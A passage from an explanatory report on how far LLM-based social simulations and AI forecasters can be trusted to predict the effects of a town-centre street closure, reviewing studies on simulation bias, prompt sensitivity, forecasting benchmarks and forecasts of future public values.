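Better information can narrow some of these gaps. With demographics alone, the difference in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 percentage points. With interviews and survey answers, it was 2.7, which is no larger than the difference in how consistently the groups repeated their own answers. So some of the remaining gap may reflect people changing their answers more than missing information about them. But only 2.3% of the participants, about 24 people, had not finished high school, while the target was 10.6%. That is too few to show that interviews solve the problem for this group. All the interviews were also in English.

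The groups that simulations represent worst include many of the people whom councils already struggle to reach. The council might simulate a tenant who works nights and has little money because she is unlikely to attend a meeting about the closure. If it uses only her demographic profile, it will probably get a typical answer for people like her, and simulations are less accurate for those people to begin with. With an ordinary survey, the council could at least see that few night workers had replied. A silicon sample would hide that gap by filling in their answers.

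The council could build a better agent by interviewing the tenant for two hours, but it could simply ask her about the closure instead. The agent might still be useful later for trying out follow-up questions, such as whether she would prefer deliveries before seven or after ten. The council should check the agent's answers with her before relying on them, particularly if it has never compared the agent's predictions with her actual views.

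## Can a simulated society be trusted about collective outcomes?

A council could check every simulated resident against the real one and still get a bad forecast for the street, because whether the shops survive depends on how residents and traders react to one another. Those reactions can magnify small errors or cancel large ones. So far, simulated societies are good enough to suggest possibilities worth investigating, but not to predict how a new policy will turn out. In some tests, they got a group's overall behaviour roughly right but the behaviour of its individual members wrong. In others, the result changed completely when researchers reformatted a prompt.

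### One trader's threshold

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed how much a collective outcome can depend on one person. A person's threshold is the number of others who must do something before that person will do it too. Granovetter's main example was joining a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to traders leaving a street.

Suppose the closed street has 100 traders, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The trader with a threshold of 0 leaves whatever the others do. That departure prompts the trader with a threshold of 1 to leave, their two departures prompt the next, and so on until the street is empty. If the trader with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first trader would still leave, but nobody would follow a single departure, so 99 shops would stay open.

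A simulation could therefore get 99 of the 100 thresholds right, miss the other by one, and be wrong about how almost everyone in the crowd behaves. Inferring people's dispositions from the crowd's behavior is just as risky. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing one crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds were almost identical.

Real thresholds would not be so neatly spaced, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. While the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, stayed below about 12.2, no more than about six people in 100 joined in. Just above that point, nearly everyone did. This is a problem for simulations that use language-model agents, which tend to vary less than real people. If the real traders' thresholds had a standard deviation of 14, Granovetter's method would predict that nearly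 all of them would leave. If the simulated traders had the same average threshold but varied only 70% as much, as agents given only demographics did in Park and colleagues' survey tests, hardly any would leave.

Errors can also cancel out. If a simulation sends the baker's customers to the retail park and keeps the butcher's customers in town, when the reverse happens in reality, it may still predict the right number of shoppers in each place.

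Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found a less obvious way for a group to be more predictable than its members. They modeled people who sometimes act too early or too late, mostly when participation is close to their threshold. Someone whose threshold is 10 percentage points above the current participation rate joins about 12% of the time, and someone whose threshold is 30 points above it joins about once in 400 times. They drew 100 groups of 100 people from Granovetter's bell curve at its tipping point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. When people made these small mistakes, practically every group reached full participation within 25 rounds, because sooner or later someone joined early and got the group past the point where it would have stalled.

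So a simulation can predict that the street will empty without predicting which trader will leave next. But it needs roughly the right amount of randomness and a large enough group. With only ten people, Macy and Evtushenko's outcomes remained almost as unpredictable as before, so a street with a dozen shops may be too small to predict. Randomness also made outcomes less predictable in some groups that had too few people willing to start.

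### Right totals from wrong behaviour

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, June 2026) compared LLM agents with people who had played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. In each round, players either cooperated with all their neighbours or defected against all of them. Two neighbours who both cooperated earned 7 points each, and two who both defected earned nothing. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 points and the cooperator earned nothing. The agents played on the same two networks as the people, a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each and an irregular network of 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. The prompts called the choices green and brown to make the model less likely to recognise the game.

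The researchers tested nine models, which cooperated at very different rates, and continued with a version of Llama 4 because its rate was closest to the human average on the grid. Its agents behaved broadly like the human participants. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the shape of the network made little difference.

| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation, grid | 36.8% | 29.1% |
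| Average cooperation, irregular network | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Standard deviation between players, grid | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Standard deviation between players, irregular network | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |

Some of the agreement on the grid arises because the model was chosen for fitting the grid best. The irregular network is a fairer test, and the agents' average there was 9 points too low. On both networks, the correlation between the human and simulated cooperation rates over time was about 0.6, but the correlation between their round-to-round changes was below 0.3.

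The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. People based their choices on how many neighbours had just cooperated and what they themselves had just done. On the grid, the agents' chance of cooperating again after a cooperative move differed from people's by 39 percentage points on average. After defecting, the agents' response to cooperative neighbours was the opposite of people's. When Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, the 39-point error fell to 25, so a lack of randomness was only part of the problem.

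A simulation can get the current total about right and still miss the total under a council's new policy, because the policy changes the conditions people respond to and the simulation may have their responses wrong. Suppose each resident's chance of shopping in the town centre this week is 20% plus half the share of residents who shopped there last week, because people like a busy street. The share settles at 40%, since 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. If each simulated resident has a 40% chance whatever the others do, the simulated total matches the real one week after week.

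Then the council closes the street, which lowers everyone's chance by 10 points. In the simulation, the share falls to 30% and stays there. In the real town, it also falls to 30% in the first week, but the quieter street puts more people off, and the share eventually settles at 20%. Data from ordinary weeks could not have revealed the error, and even the first week after the closure would have seemed to confirm the forecast. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that a matching total may be informative when conditions stay close to those already tested, but a council that wants to predict the effect of a closure is asking about changed conditions.

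### How easily the results change

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (May 2026), Ye, Cao and colleagues studied how much a simulation's results depend on details that researchers rarely think about. They had two agents play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Every persona described a strategic player who wanted to maximise its own score. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times.

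With GPT-5.2, agents whose persona was written as a bulleted list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than agents whose persona was written as a paragraph. The format made a difference of about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2. A council that simulated its residents could therefore conclude that they were generous or selfish because of how a programmer formatted the personas. Testing only DeepSeek would have missed the problem, and its consistency does not show that it was right, since a model can give the same wrong answer in every format.

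Other details mattered much less. Changing how the agents' prompts presented earlier rounds usually moved cooperation by less than 10 points. Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents with fixed opinions on regulating AI. Showing each agent ten posts instead of five raised the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 54% to 57%, while changing the length of their memories had no significant effect. Researchers could not easily have guessed which details would matter, so they have to test them.

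Ye and colleagues want researchers to run a robustness audit, which repeats a simulation with reasonable changes and reports which conclusions survive. They distinguish changes to the wording or format, which should not affect the conclusions, from changes to the simulated world, which may legitimately affect them. If a conclusion holds only when traders know one another well, researchers should limit it to streets where they do. If it holds only when the personas are written as paragraphs, researchers have little reason to believe it. Ye and colleagues would accept a light audit for a simulation that only generates ideas, but they set the highest standard for claims about policies. One objection is that surveys and older computer models are also sensitive to design choices. Ye and colleagues reply that those fields have developed ways to check for this sensitivity, and that simulations with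 language models need their own.

A simulation can also suppress disagreement. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) ran 120 simulated deliberations about two policy questions. In each deliberation, three agents argued for different options, and seven others read the debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings. Sela gave each of the seven a value to judge by, such as simplicity or willingness to take risks, and gave three of them the same value, security. In 50 deliberations, a single small language model produced every agent's text. In the other 70, each of the seven ranking agents ran on a different small model.

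Sela measured agreement among seven votes on three options, using a scale from 14.3% (the most even split possible) to 100% (unanimity). One question was whether child welfare services should give families intensive help at home, place children elsewhere, or continue with standard practice. Using a mix of models lowered average agreement on this question from 70.9% to 46.1%, so the most popular option received, on average, about 4.5 of the seven votes instead of 5.6. On a housing question, agreement fell from 46.0% to 22.9%, or from about 4.5 votes to 3.4.

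Intensive help for families won all 25 child welfare deliberations with a single model and 32 of 35 with a mix of models. Some of that agreement was reasonable, because intensive help gave families more resources than the alternatives did. The housing results are more worrying. Public housing won 23 of 25 deliberations with the single model, but with the mix, rent control won 15, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, and 5 were tied. A council that used only the single model might have mistaken public housing's repeated wins for broad support among people with different values.

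Sela suggests two causes. Agents that run on the same model share its leanings regardless of the values their prompts assign, and agents with minority values give in to the majority's arguments during the debate. Letting agents reconsider did not help. Small models that were shown opposing arguments either kept their position entirely or abandoned it, and none changed its vote in ten runs when Sela had them reread their own reasoning for inconsistencies.

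More disagreement is not necessarily more realistic, though. Sela had no human deliberations to compare with the simulated ones. The three evaluators that shared the value of security also behaved quite differently from one another, so some of the extra disagreement came from differences between the models, not between the values. A stronger model checked whether each evaluator's reasoning followed from its assigned value. For pairs of values that should conflict, both sides passed only about half the time. Larger models might do better, but Sela did not test whether a single one could represent all seven evaluators.

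### Would better agents be enough?

*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) argues that even much more lifelike agents might not make simulated societies trustworthy. Believable agents may be inaccurate, and even accurate agents need a realistic environment, including the rules and incentives they face, who sees which information, who acts when, and what each agent knows at the start. For example, a designer who puts a council notice into every agent's prompt has assumed that everyone reads council notices.

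Granovetter's model supports the point about the environment. In one set of simulations, Granovetter's team kept the thresholds at 0 to 99, which lead all 100 people to join when everyone has equal influence. The team then added friendships and gave friends more influence than strangers. In most of the settings tested, the most common result was that only one person joined. The thresholds hadn't changed, so even perfect copies of the traders could produce a bad forecast if the simulation had the wrong friendships.

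Li and Tao therefore want designers to specify the environment openly and record how it changes. Some researchers worry that this would bring back the rigid assumptions of older agent-based models. Li and Tao reply that leaving the rules out only moves the assumptions into prompts and software, where they are harder to find.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is more hopeful. It identifies five problems: simulated people are too alike, misrepresent some groups, try too hard to please, may reach humanlike answers in ways humans don't, and may fail in unfamiliar situations. It argues that researchers can make progress on all five, partly because most studies have used only a few of the available methods. For example, researchers can ask a model to predict people's behaviour as an expert would, instead of asking it to role-play them.

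The most impressive evidence in favor is a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues, in which GPT-4 predicted the average effects found in 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. After an adjustment for measurement error, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.91, compared with 0.84 for ordinary people's predictions. Experts, who made predictions for only some of the studies, did about as well as GPT-4. This is good evidence that a language model can predict a group's average response. But GPT-4 was forecasting the results of survey experiments, not simulating a society whose members could influence one another. Its success is therefore little evidence that a simulation would correctly predict chain reactions, such as traders leaving a street because others have left.

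In practice, the two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Anthis and colleagues recommend today's simulations for pilot and exploratory studies, where false alarms do little harm, and count large-scale policy experiments among the hardest uses. The council could follow that advice now. If a simulated street empties after three shops leave, the council shouldn't treat that as a forecast, but it could ask the real traders how many departures would make them consider leaving.

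### Testing a simulated town

To find out whether a simulation deserves more trust than that, the council could test it on other towns that have closed their centres. According to *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026), most earlier work on simulating behaviour with language models has not calibrated the models against what people actually did.

The test should use closures that took effect after the language model's training data ends. Otherwise the model may have read about the results and could answer correctly from memory. The researchers should include every such closure they can find data for, not just the famous successes, and give the simulation only information that was available before each closure. They should also publish its predictions before anyone collects the results. Anthis and colleagues recommend this, preferably alongside forecasts from human experts.

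The council then needs a simple method to compare the simulation with. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes one such comparison, running classic models, including Schelling's model of segregation, once with their original rules and once with a language model making the decisions. The council could also use the average result of earlier closures, or ask the language model for a forecast without simulating anyone. If that forecast is as accurate as the simulation's, simulating the town hasn't improved the prediction.

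The following table uses invented figures for the percentage change in visitors a year after a closure.

| Town | Actual change | Forecast of no change | Average of earlier closures | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| B | +4 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| C | +1 | 0 | +3 | +5 |
| D | +9 | 0 | +3 | +6 |
| Average error | | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

The simulation does best here, but without town A it would only tie with the average of earlier closures. Four towns are too few to tell which of the two methods is better.

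The researchers should also repeat every forecast with several language models, different persona formats and wordings, and many random starts, and report the whole range of results. If the average error is 3.5 with one model but 8 with another that seemed equally suitable beforehand, publishing only the 3.5 would mislead the council. They should also test changes that ought to make no difference, such as listing the bus routes in a different order. If reordering the routes changes the forecast as much as closing the street does, the council cannot use the simulation to predict the effect of the closure.

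Finally, the researchers should check who changed their behaviour and in response to what, since a simulation can get the total right but the individual responses wrong. *GPS-Bench* offers a precedent by scoring simulated policy actors against the public record of what the real ones did. For the town, the researchers could compare simulated drivers from the villages with real ones, and check whether simulated traders reacted as real ones did when a neighbouring shop closed. Before the test, the council should decide how much better the simulation has to be than the simple forecasts. If it falls short, the council should use the average of earlier closures, which costs almost nothing to calculate.

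## How well can AI forecast what an untried policy would do?

The council could skip the simulated town and ask an AI system directly how likely the closure is to cut the shops' takings. As of late 2026, AI forecasters roughly match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Language models also predict the average results of many social experiments well enough to be useful. There is much less evidence that they can predict the effect of a policy nobody has tried, partly because such forecasts are hard to score.

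### From a question to a score

Most AI forecasters do more than ask a language model for a forecast. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) described an early system that searched for relevant information, generated forecasts and combined them. Cassi AI's system, one of the strongest in 2026, works similarly. It generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters out anything irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final forecast.

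For the closure, the sub-questions might include how many shoppers arrive by car and what happened in similar towns. If three models then estimate the chance of a fall in takings at 55%, 60% and 80%, the average is 65%. As with simulated agents, averaging does not remove errors the models share, such as those from training on the same optimistic reports. Developers can also correct a system's calibration, meaning how well its probabilities match how often events happen. If takings fell in only half of the cases it rated at 65%, developers could lower its future 65% forecasts to about 50%.

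The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose ten towns close their centres and takings fall in seven of them. A 70% forecast of a fall in each town scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for each of those seven and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 for each of the other three.

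| Forecast that takings will fall | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% for every town | 0.30 |
| 50% for every town | 0.25 |
| 70% for every town | 0.21 |
| 90% for the seven towns where they fell, 20% for the other three | 0.019 |

If a policy works in 70% of towns, a forecaster who gives every town a 70% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which towns it will work in. A council responsible for a single town needs a forecaster who can distinguish that town from the others.

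### AI forecasters against the experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions come from databases of things like share prices and from prediction markets, which often cover one-off events. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would match them around November. But by July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's was also the first AI system to rank above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions.

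Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that these systems were being compared with predictions that the superforecasters made in 2024 and had not updated. The institute accepts that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving AI bots and professional forecasters the same new questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. On Metaculus's scale, that is like giving the actual outcome a 70% chance instead of 69.8%. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, or about 70% against 57%. Professionals still took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually. A team of all 274 bots did about 12 points worse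 than the professionals, so adding forecasters to an average does not always improve it.

A year before writing *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), De Neufville argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind, noting in August that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the tournament results support his new view.

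In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, expert forecasters judged that the best AI agents failed mainly at assessing leaders' incentives and whether leaders would follow through on their plans. This remaining weakness is important for policy because an AI system might forecast the effects of the closure the council announced, when the council would actually exempt every trader who complained.

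### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments are closer to what the council wants to know, because they measure what an intervention changes. For the 2024 study *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues took 70 survey experiments, had GPT-4 answer as Americans who had seen different messages, and compared the answers to predict each message's effect. The predicted effects correlated highly with the actual ones. The correlation was also high for unpublished studies, which GPT-4 could not have read about, at 0.90 before any adjustment for measurement error.

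Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their size wrong. If three leaflets raise support for the closure by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Bickley, an economist writing about the version of the study that *Nature* published in 2026, notes that GPT-4 made roughly this mistake, predicting effects about twice as large as the real ones. Its predictions could help a council pick the best leaflet, but not decide whether that leaflet was worth printing. Combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones gave more accurate results than using either alone.

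Newer models seem much better at judging the size of effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the plans that economists had registered before their studies and asked how large each effect would be. The results came out after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search the web. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers.

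Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, so if shops' weekly takings have a standard deviation of £2,000, an effect of 0.1 is £200. Always predicting no effect gave an average squared error of 0.040. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave 0.035, and Astra's forecasts gave 0.021. The square roots of these errors, which are in standard deviations, are 0.20, 0.19 and 0.15. Astra's advantage is substantial, though smaller than the squared errors suggest. Some of Astra's error comes from chance variation in the studies.

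The models also gave a range for each effect, meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, between 75% and 83% of results fell within the range, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. A council could therefore use the width of the range to judge how far to trust a forecast.

But Vivalt could include only studies with detailed plans, and these may be the easiest to forecast. Of the 39 papers that passed the first checks, 37 used randomised designs. The other two studied school phone bans and limits on using food benefits to buy sugary drinks. These two are the most like a street closure, but they are too few to show how well AI forecasts such policies.

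Results can also be much worse when a model has to predict what people do. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change. The simulated answers were nearly as close to real ones as those of a conventional statistical model trained on human data, but the errors in the estimated effects were about twice as large. These errors were largest for actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real people and 0.39 among simulated people, and one prompt raised the simulated figure to 0.75. A model with this fault could take residents' support for the closure as a sign that they would walk to the shops.

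Li and Ji used small models that are now old, so newer ones may do better. But when they chose the prompt that made individual answers most realistic, the error in the estimated effect grew in eight of nine cases. This is further evidence that realistic answers do not guarantee realistic responses to a new policy.

### The street that nobody sees

The council has no control group, because it has only one street, which it will either close or leave open. If it closes the street and takings fall by 4%, the change may still have helped, because online shopping might have cut takings by 6% without the closure. The council would also have to wait a year or more for the figures, and by then it might have changed the bus routes too.

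Researchers can estimate the missing outcome. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) tests forecasts about five policy changes to a fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network. A statistical model uses activity before each change to estimate what would have happened without it. Language models and 12 people familiar with the system forecast whether activity would be more than 20% above that estimate, more than 20% below it, or in between. If the estimate is wrong, a good forecast can get a bad score. The 20% band would also be too wide for the town, where a 10% fall in takings could close the bakery.

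### "If the closure passes, trade will rise"

A forecaster can be right that trade will probably rise if the closure passes, even though the closure would hurt trade. This could happen if the local economy is equally likely to grow or shrink next year, and councils are more likely to approve closures when it is growing.

| | Economy grows | Economy shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the council closes the street | 80% | 20% |
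| Chance that trade rises if the street is closed | 70% | 20% |
| Chance that trade rises if it stays open | 80% | 30% |

Closing the street lowers the chance of a rise in trade by 10 percentage points, whether the town's economy is growing or shrinking. In an example with 100 such towns, 50 have growing economies. Of those, 40 close their streets, and trade rises in 28 of the 40. Of the 50 with shrinking economies, 10 close their streets, and trade rises in 2 of the 10. So trade rises in 30 of the 50 towns that close their streets, or 60%. It rises in 20 of the 50 that keep their streets open, or 40%, made up of 8 of the 10 with growing economies and 12 of the 40 with shrinking ones.

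A forecaster who gives trade a 60% chance of rising if the street closure passes, and 40% if it fails, will be perfectly calibrated. But a council that reads the difference as the effect of the closure will expect closing the street to raise the chance by 20 points, when closing it would actually lower the chance by 10. If every town closed its street regardless of the economy, trade would rise in 45% of them, compared with 55% if every town kept its street open.

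The 60% and 40% forecasts are conditional, while the 45% and 55% forecasts are causal. Statisticians write a conditional forecast as P(Y | X), the probability of Y given that X happens, and a causal forecast as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. The difference has long troubled supporters of futarchy, a proposal to choose policies with prediction markets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives the example of a hypothetical market on whether America would suffer a nuclear attack if voters elected Hillary Clinton. The price could be high simply because Kim Jong-un staying in power would make both her election and an attack more likely.

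The obvious remedy is to ask about the closure separately for a growing and a shrinking economy, then weight each answer by how likely that economy is. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that AI makes this practical at scale. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have 1,024 combinations, which would be too much work for people but is manageable for a machine. However, the forecaster has to include the circumstances that matter and leave out the closure's own results. Holding the number of shoppers fixed, for example, would remove much of the harm to trade from the forecast.

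Alexander knows of no studies of how well this works. He reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions.

### Playing the same game twice

In a computer game, researchers can see what happens both with and without a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations trade, build and fight. The researchers copied a saved game, made one change, such as giving a civilisation 500 gold, and let the copy continue. Forecasts got worse the further ahead they looked. On questions about quantities, the average error was nearly five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead.

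*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the same game to test whether 11 language models could predict the effects of such changes. Most predicted the direction better than chance but got the size badly wrong. On the scale used for size, a perfect forecast earns 1 and predicting no effect earns 0. If a closure would reduce trade by 4% and a model forecast a 10% fall, the 6-point error would exceed the effect itself, and the score would be 1 − 6/4 = −0.5. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08, and nine of the 11 scored below −0.3. The models also changed their forecasts about as much for trivial edits as for real ones.

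These results look much worse than Vivalt's, but the tasks differ. Economists have published decades of experiments for a model to learn from, and each reports an average over many people. A single run of Freeciv involves more luck, and Li and colleagues had altered the game's code. When they gave GPT-5.6 Sol a manual and tools for working with the game, its score rose from −0.60 to 0.13. Forecasting the closure falls between the two tasks, since other towns have closed their centres. For a policy with no close precedent, such as a new kind of currency, the Freeciv results may be the better guide to how well AI can forecast.

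### Calculating the direct effects

Governments already use tax-and-benefit microsimulation to estimate some of a policy's effects. It applies the actual rules, before and after a change, to data on individual households. Suppose the council wants to replace its lost parking income with a £60 household levy that exempts those on low incomes. It has a survey of 500 households, each representing 20 in the town, and 150 of them would be exempt. The other 350 represent 7,000 households, so the levy would raise £420,000 if they all paid, and the council could see which kinds of household would pay it.

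The calculation is reliable because it needs no theory of human behaviour, but it therefore leaves out anyone who moves away, works different hours or spends less in the shops because of the levy. Modellers can add assumptions about such responses, but these are forecasts and can be wrong. Microsimulation also helps little in forecasting the effects of the closure, because no rule determines where drivers shop.

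Language models might help predict the behaviour missing from microsimulations. In *Testing Cross-Model Consistency in Economic and Policy Predictions*, the head of PolicyEngine, a microsimulation non-profit, expresses interest in combining the two methods. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which Chinese workers would enrol in a pension. Much of the model's improvement came from adding the pension rules and estimates from a conventional statistical model to the prompt.

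### Why weather forecasters improve faster

A weather service that forecasts rain for 100 towns can check 100 forecasts the next day and 36,500 in a year. If it rains on only half the days that the service rated at 70%, the forecasters soon find out and can correct the model. The council gets only one result, perhaps after a year, and never sees what the alternative would have done. Its forecast can also affect the outcome, because traders may leave a street after hearing that it will fail, whereas rain doesn't respond to forecasts.

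Policy forecasters could still test their forecasts more often, for example by forecasting figures that arrive within weeks, such as visitor counts and applications to rent empty shops. If several towns wanted to close their streets and agreed to draw lots for who went first, the others would serve as a control group, and the state of the economy would not determine which towns closed their streets first. Neither method would test forecasts about values, such as whether residents will come to care more about quiet.

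Vivalt suggests concentrating research where AI forecasts are uncertain and the results could change a decision. Suppose the council would accept a 5% loss of trade but no more. If the forecast ranges from a 12% loss to a 3% gain, a trial closure could be well worth running. If it ranges from a 3% loss to a 2% gain, and the system has a good record on other towns, the council already knows enough about trade to decide.

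## Can people simulated from today's data speak for the future?

A forecast of next year's takings doesn't cover what residents in 2075 will think of closing the street to cars. Most of today's voters will be dead by then. An AI system could let the council talk to a simulated resident from that year. For example, a councillor could type a question, and a simulated woman born in 2040 could reply that she can't imagine the street full of cars.

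A simulated person from 2075 may help a council see where present beliefs lead, but her answers come from today's data. In the best direct test so far, a language model forecast Americans' attitudes three years ahead somewhat better than a straight-line projection did, but it missed a reversal. No test has shown that AI can predict what people would value after reflection.

### The circularity objection

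A language model can simulate a person living in 2075 only from text people have already written and the designer's assumptions about 2075. According to the circularity objection, the simulated person's answers may therefore be present opinions mistaken for the views of future people.

If the designer writes in the prompt that few people in 2075 own cars, the simulated woman will probably be grateful for the closure. If the designer writes that cars have become silent and drive themselves, she may regret it. Either reply could sway a councillor, even though it follows mostly from what the designer wrote. And if the reply reflects the enthusiasm of people who already want the closure, the council counts their views twice, once as those of voters and once as those of people in 2075.

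Information theory makes the objection precise. Let F be what residents will value in 2075, D everything that goes into the simulation, including the designer's assumptions, and S the simulated person's answers. The mutual information between F and D, written I(F; D), is the amount by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about F. If S depends on F only through D, the data-processing inequality applies:

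I(F; S) ≤ I(F; D)

Simulated residents' answers cannot contain more information about the future than the data do. Suppose the residents of 2075 are equally likely to put quiet or trade first, and the majority view among today's teenagers has a 70% chance of matching theirs. If nothing else in the data is relevant, a council that asks the teenagers will be right 70% of the time. A simulated resident who gives the teenagers' view nine times out of ten, and the opposite view otherwise, will be right 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). Averaging the answers of 10,000 such residents would cancel out their errors and bring the figure back to 70%, but adding more residents could not raise it further.

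The simulation still has some value despite the inequality, since 70% is better than a coin toss. The inequality also limits only information, and people often fail to notice what their information implies. Mathematicians learn a great deal from proofs, even though a proof adds no information to the axioms. Similarly, many residents may believe that children's health matters more than drivers' convenience, and also that the traffic outside the school is acceptable. A simulated resident of 2075 might point out a conflict between these beliefs that nobody in the town had noticed.

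This is the best reply to the objection, and it shows that a simulation can teach people something about their own values. But the council can check the argument for itself, and the argument would be just as good if the model hadn't presented it as coming from 2075.

### Forecasting attitudes three years ahead

Another way to answer the objection is to forecast people's values and wait to see whether the forecasts come true. *Simulating Values*, a chapter of the online book *Society in Silico*, reports one such experiment. The PolicyEngine preprint *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) describes the method in more detail.

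Ghenis gave GPT-4o the General Social Survey's results up to 2021 on 17 attitudes, including views on marijuana, abortion and the death penalty, and asked it to predict the 2024 results. The model's training data ended in October 2023 and the 2024 survey began in April, so the data could not have included those results.

| Forecasting method | Average error | Error relative to GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|
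| GPT-4o | 4.8 points | 1.0 |
| Extending a straight line through past results | 7.2 points | 1.5 |
| Average of all past results | 10.6 points | 2.2 |

The chapter's headline 2.2-fold improvement is over the average of past results, although the chapter at one point describes it as an improvement over extrapolation. The improvement over extrapolation was 1.5-fold. The average of past results is a very weak baseline. In Ghenis's example prompt, acceptance of same-sex relations rises from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021, and the six figures average 36%, which nobody would seriously have forecast for 2024.

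The chapter's results leave out an obvious baseline, a forecast of no change, which can be hard to beat over three years. In a test over a longer period from the same project, an older OpenAI model forecast 2024 attitudes from results up to 2010, with an average error of 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. But the model's training data ran to 2021, so it may have included information about much of the change being forecast.

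### The reversal

*Simulating Values* reports that acceptance of same-sex relations fell from 72% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, and that every method missed the fall. The General Social Survey's counts do not support the 2022 figure. In its *homosex* table, 1,377 of the 2,249 people who gave a valid answer that year (61%) chose "not wrong at all". Weighting the answers to match the population might change that slightly, but is unlikely to add 11 points. If the 2024 figure is right, acceptance fell by about 6 points, not 17.

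Even that smaller fall might be partly an artefact. The General Social Survey's *What's New in 2024* warns that changes since 2021 may partly reflect new survey methods, such as letting people answer online. However, the 2024 survey repeated the 2022 design, so new methods are a weaker explanation for a fall between those two years. A separate poll, reported in Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), also found a fall in the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable, from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023 and 62% in May 2026.

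So the reversal was probably real, and the methods that predicted a further rise did worse than repeating the 2021 figure of 62%, which would have been wrong by 7 points.

Statistical forecasts with a better record failed in the same period. Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, analysed tests of bias that 2.5 million American volunteers took online between 2021 and 2024. Earlier work in the series had used data from 2007 to 2015 to forecast the next five years accurately. For the years after 2020, the models predicted that bias would generally keep falling or stay level, but it rose on all seven topics studied, including race, sexuality and age. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that political events and the rhetoric of public figures may have caused the rise. A backtest over calm years could not have shown how accurate the models would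 be during such events.

Younger people had previously shown the largest falls in bias, but they now showed larger rises. This casts doubt on Ghenis's long-range forecasts. *Simulating Values* argues that these may be more reliable than short-range ones because young people keep their views as they age and gradually replace their elders. It projects that 62% of Americans will accept same-sex relations in 2030, 72% in 2050 and 80% in 2100. The ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time are 26, 30 and 22 points wide, and it is hard to see what could justify a narrower range for 2100 than for 2030.

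### What people will value and what AI should aim at

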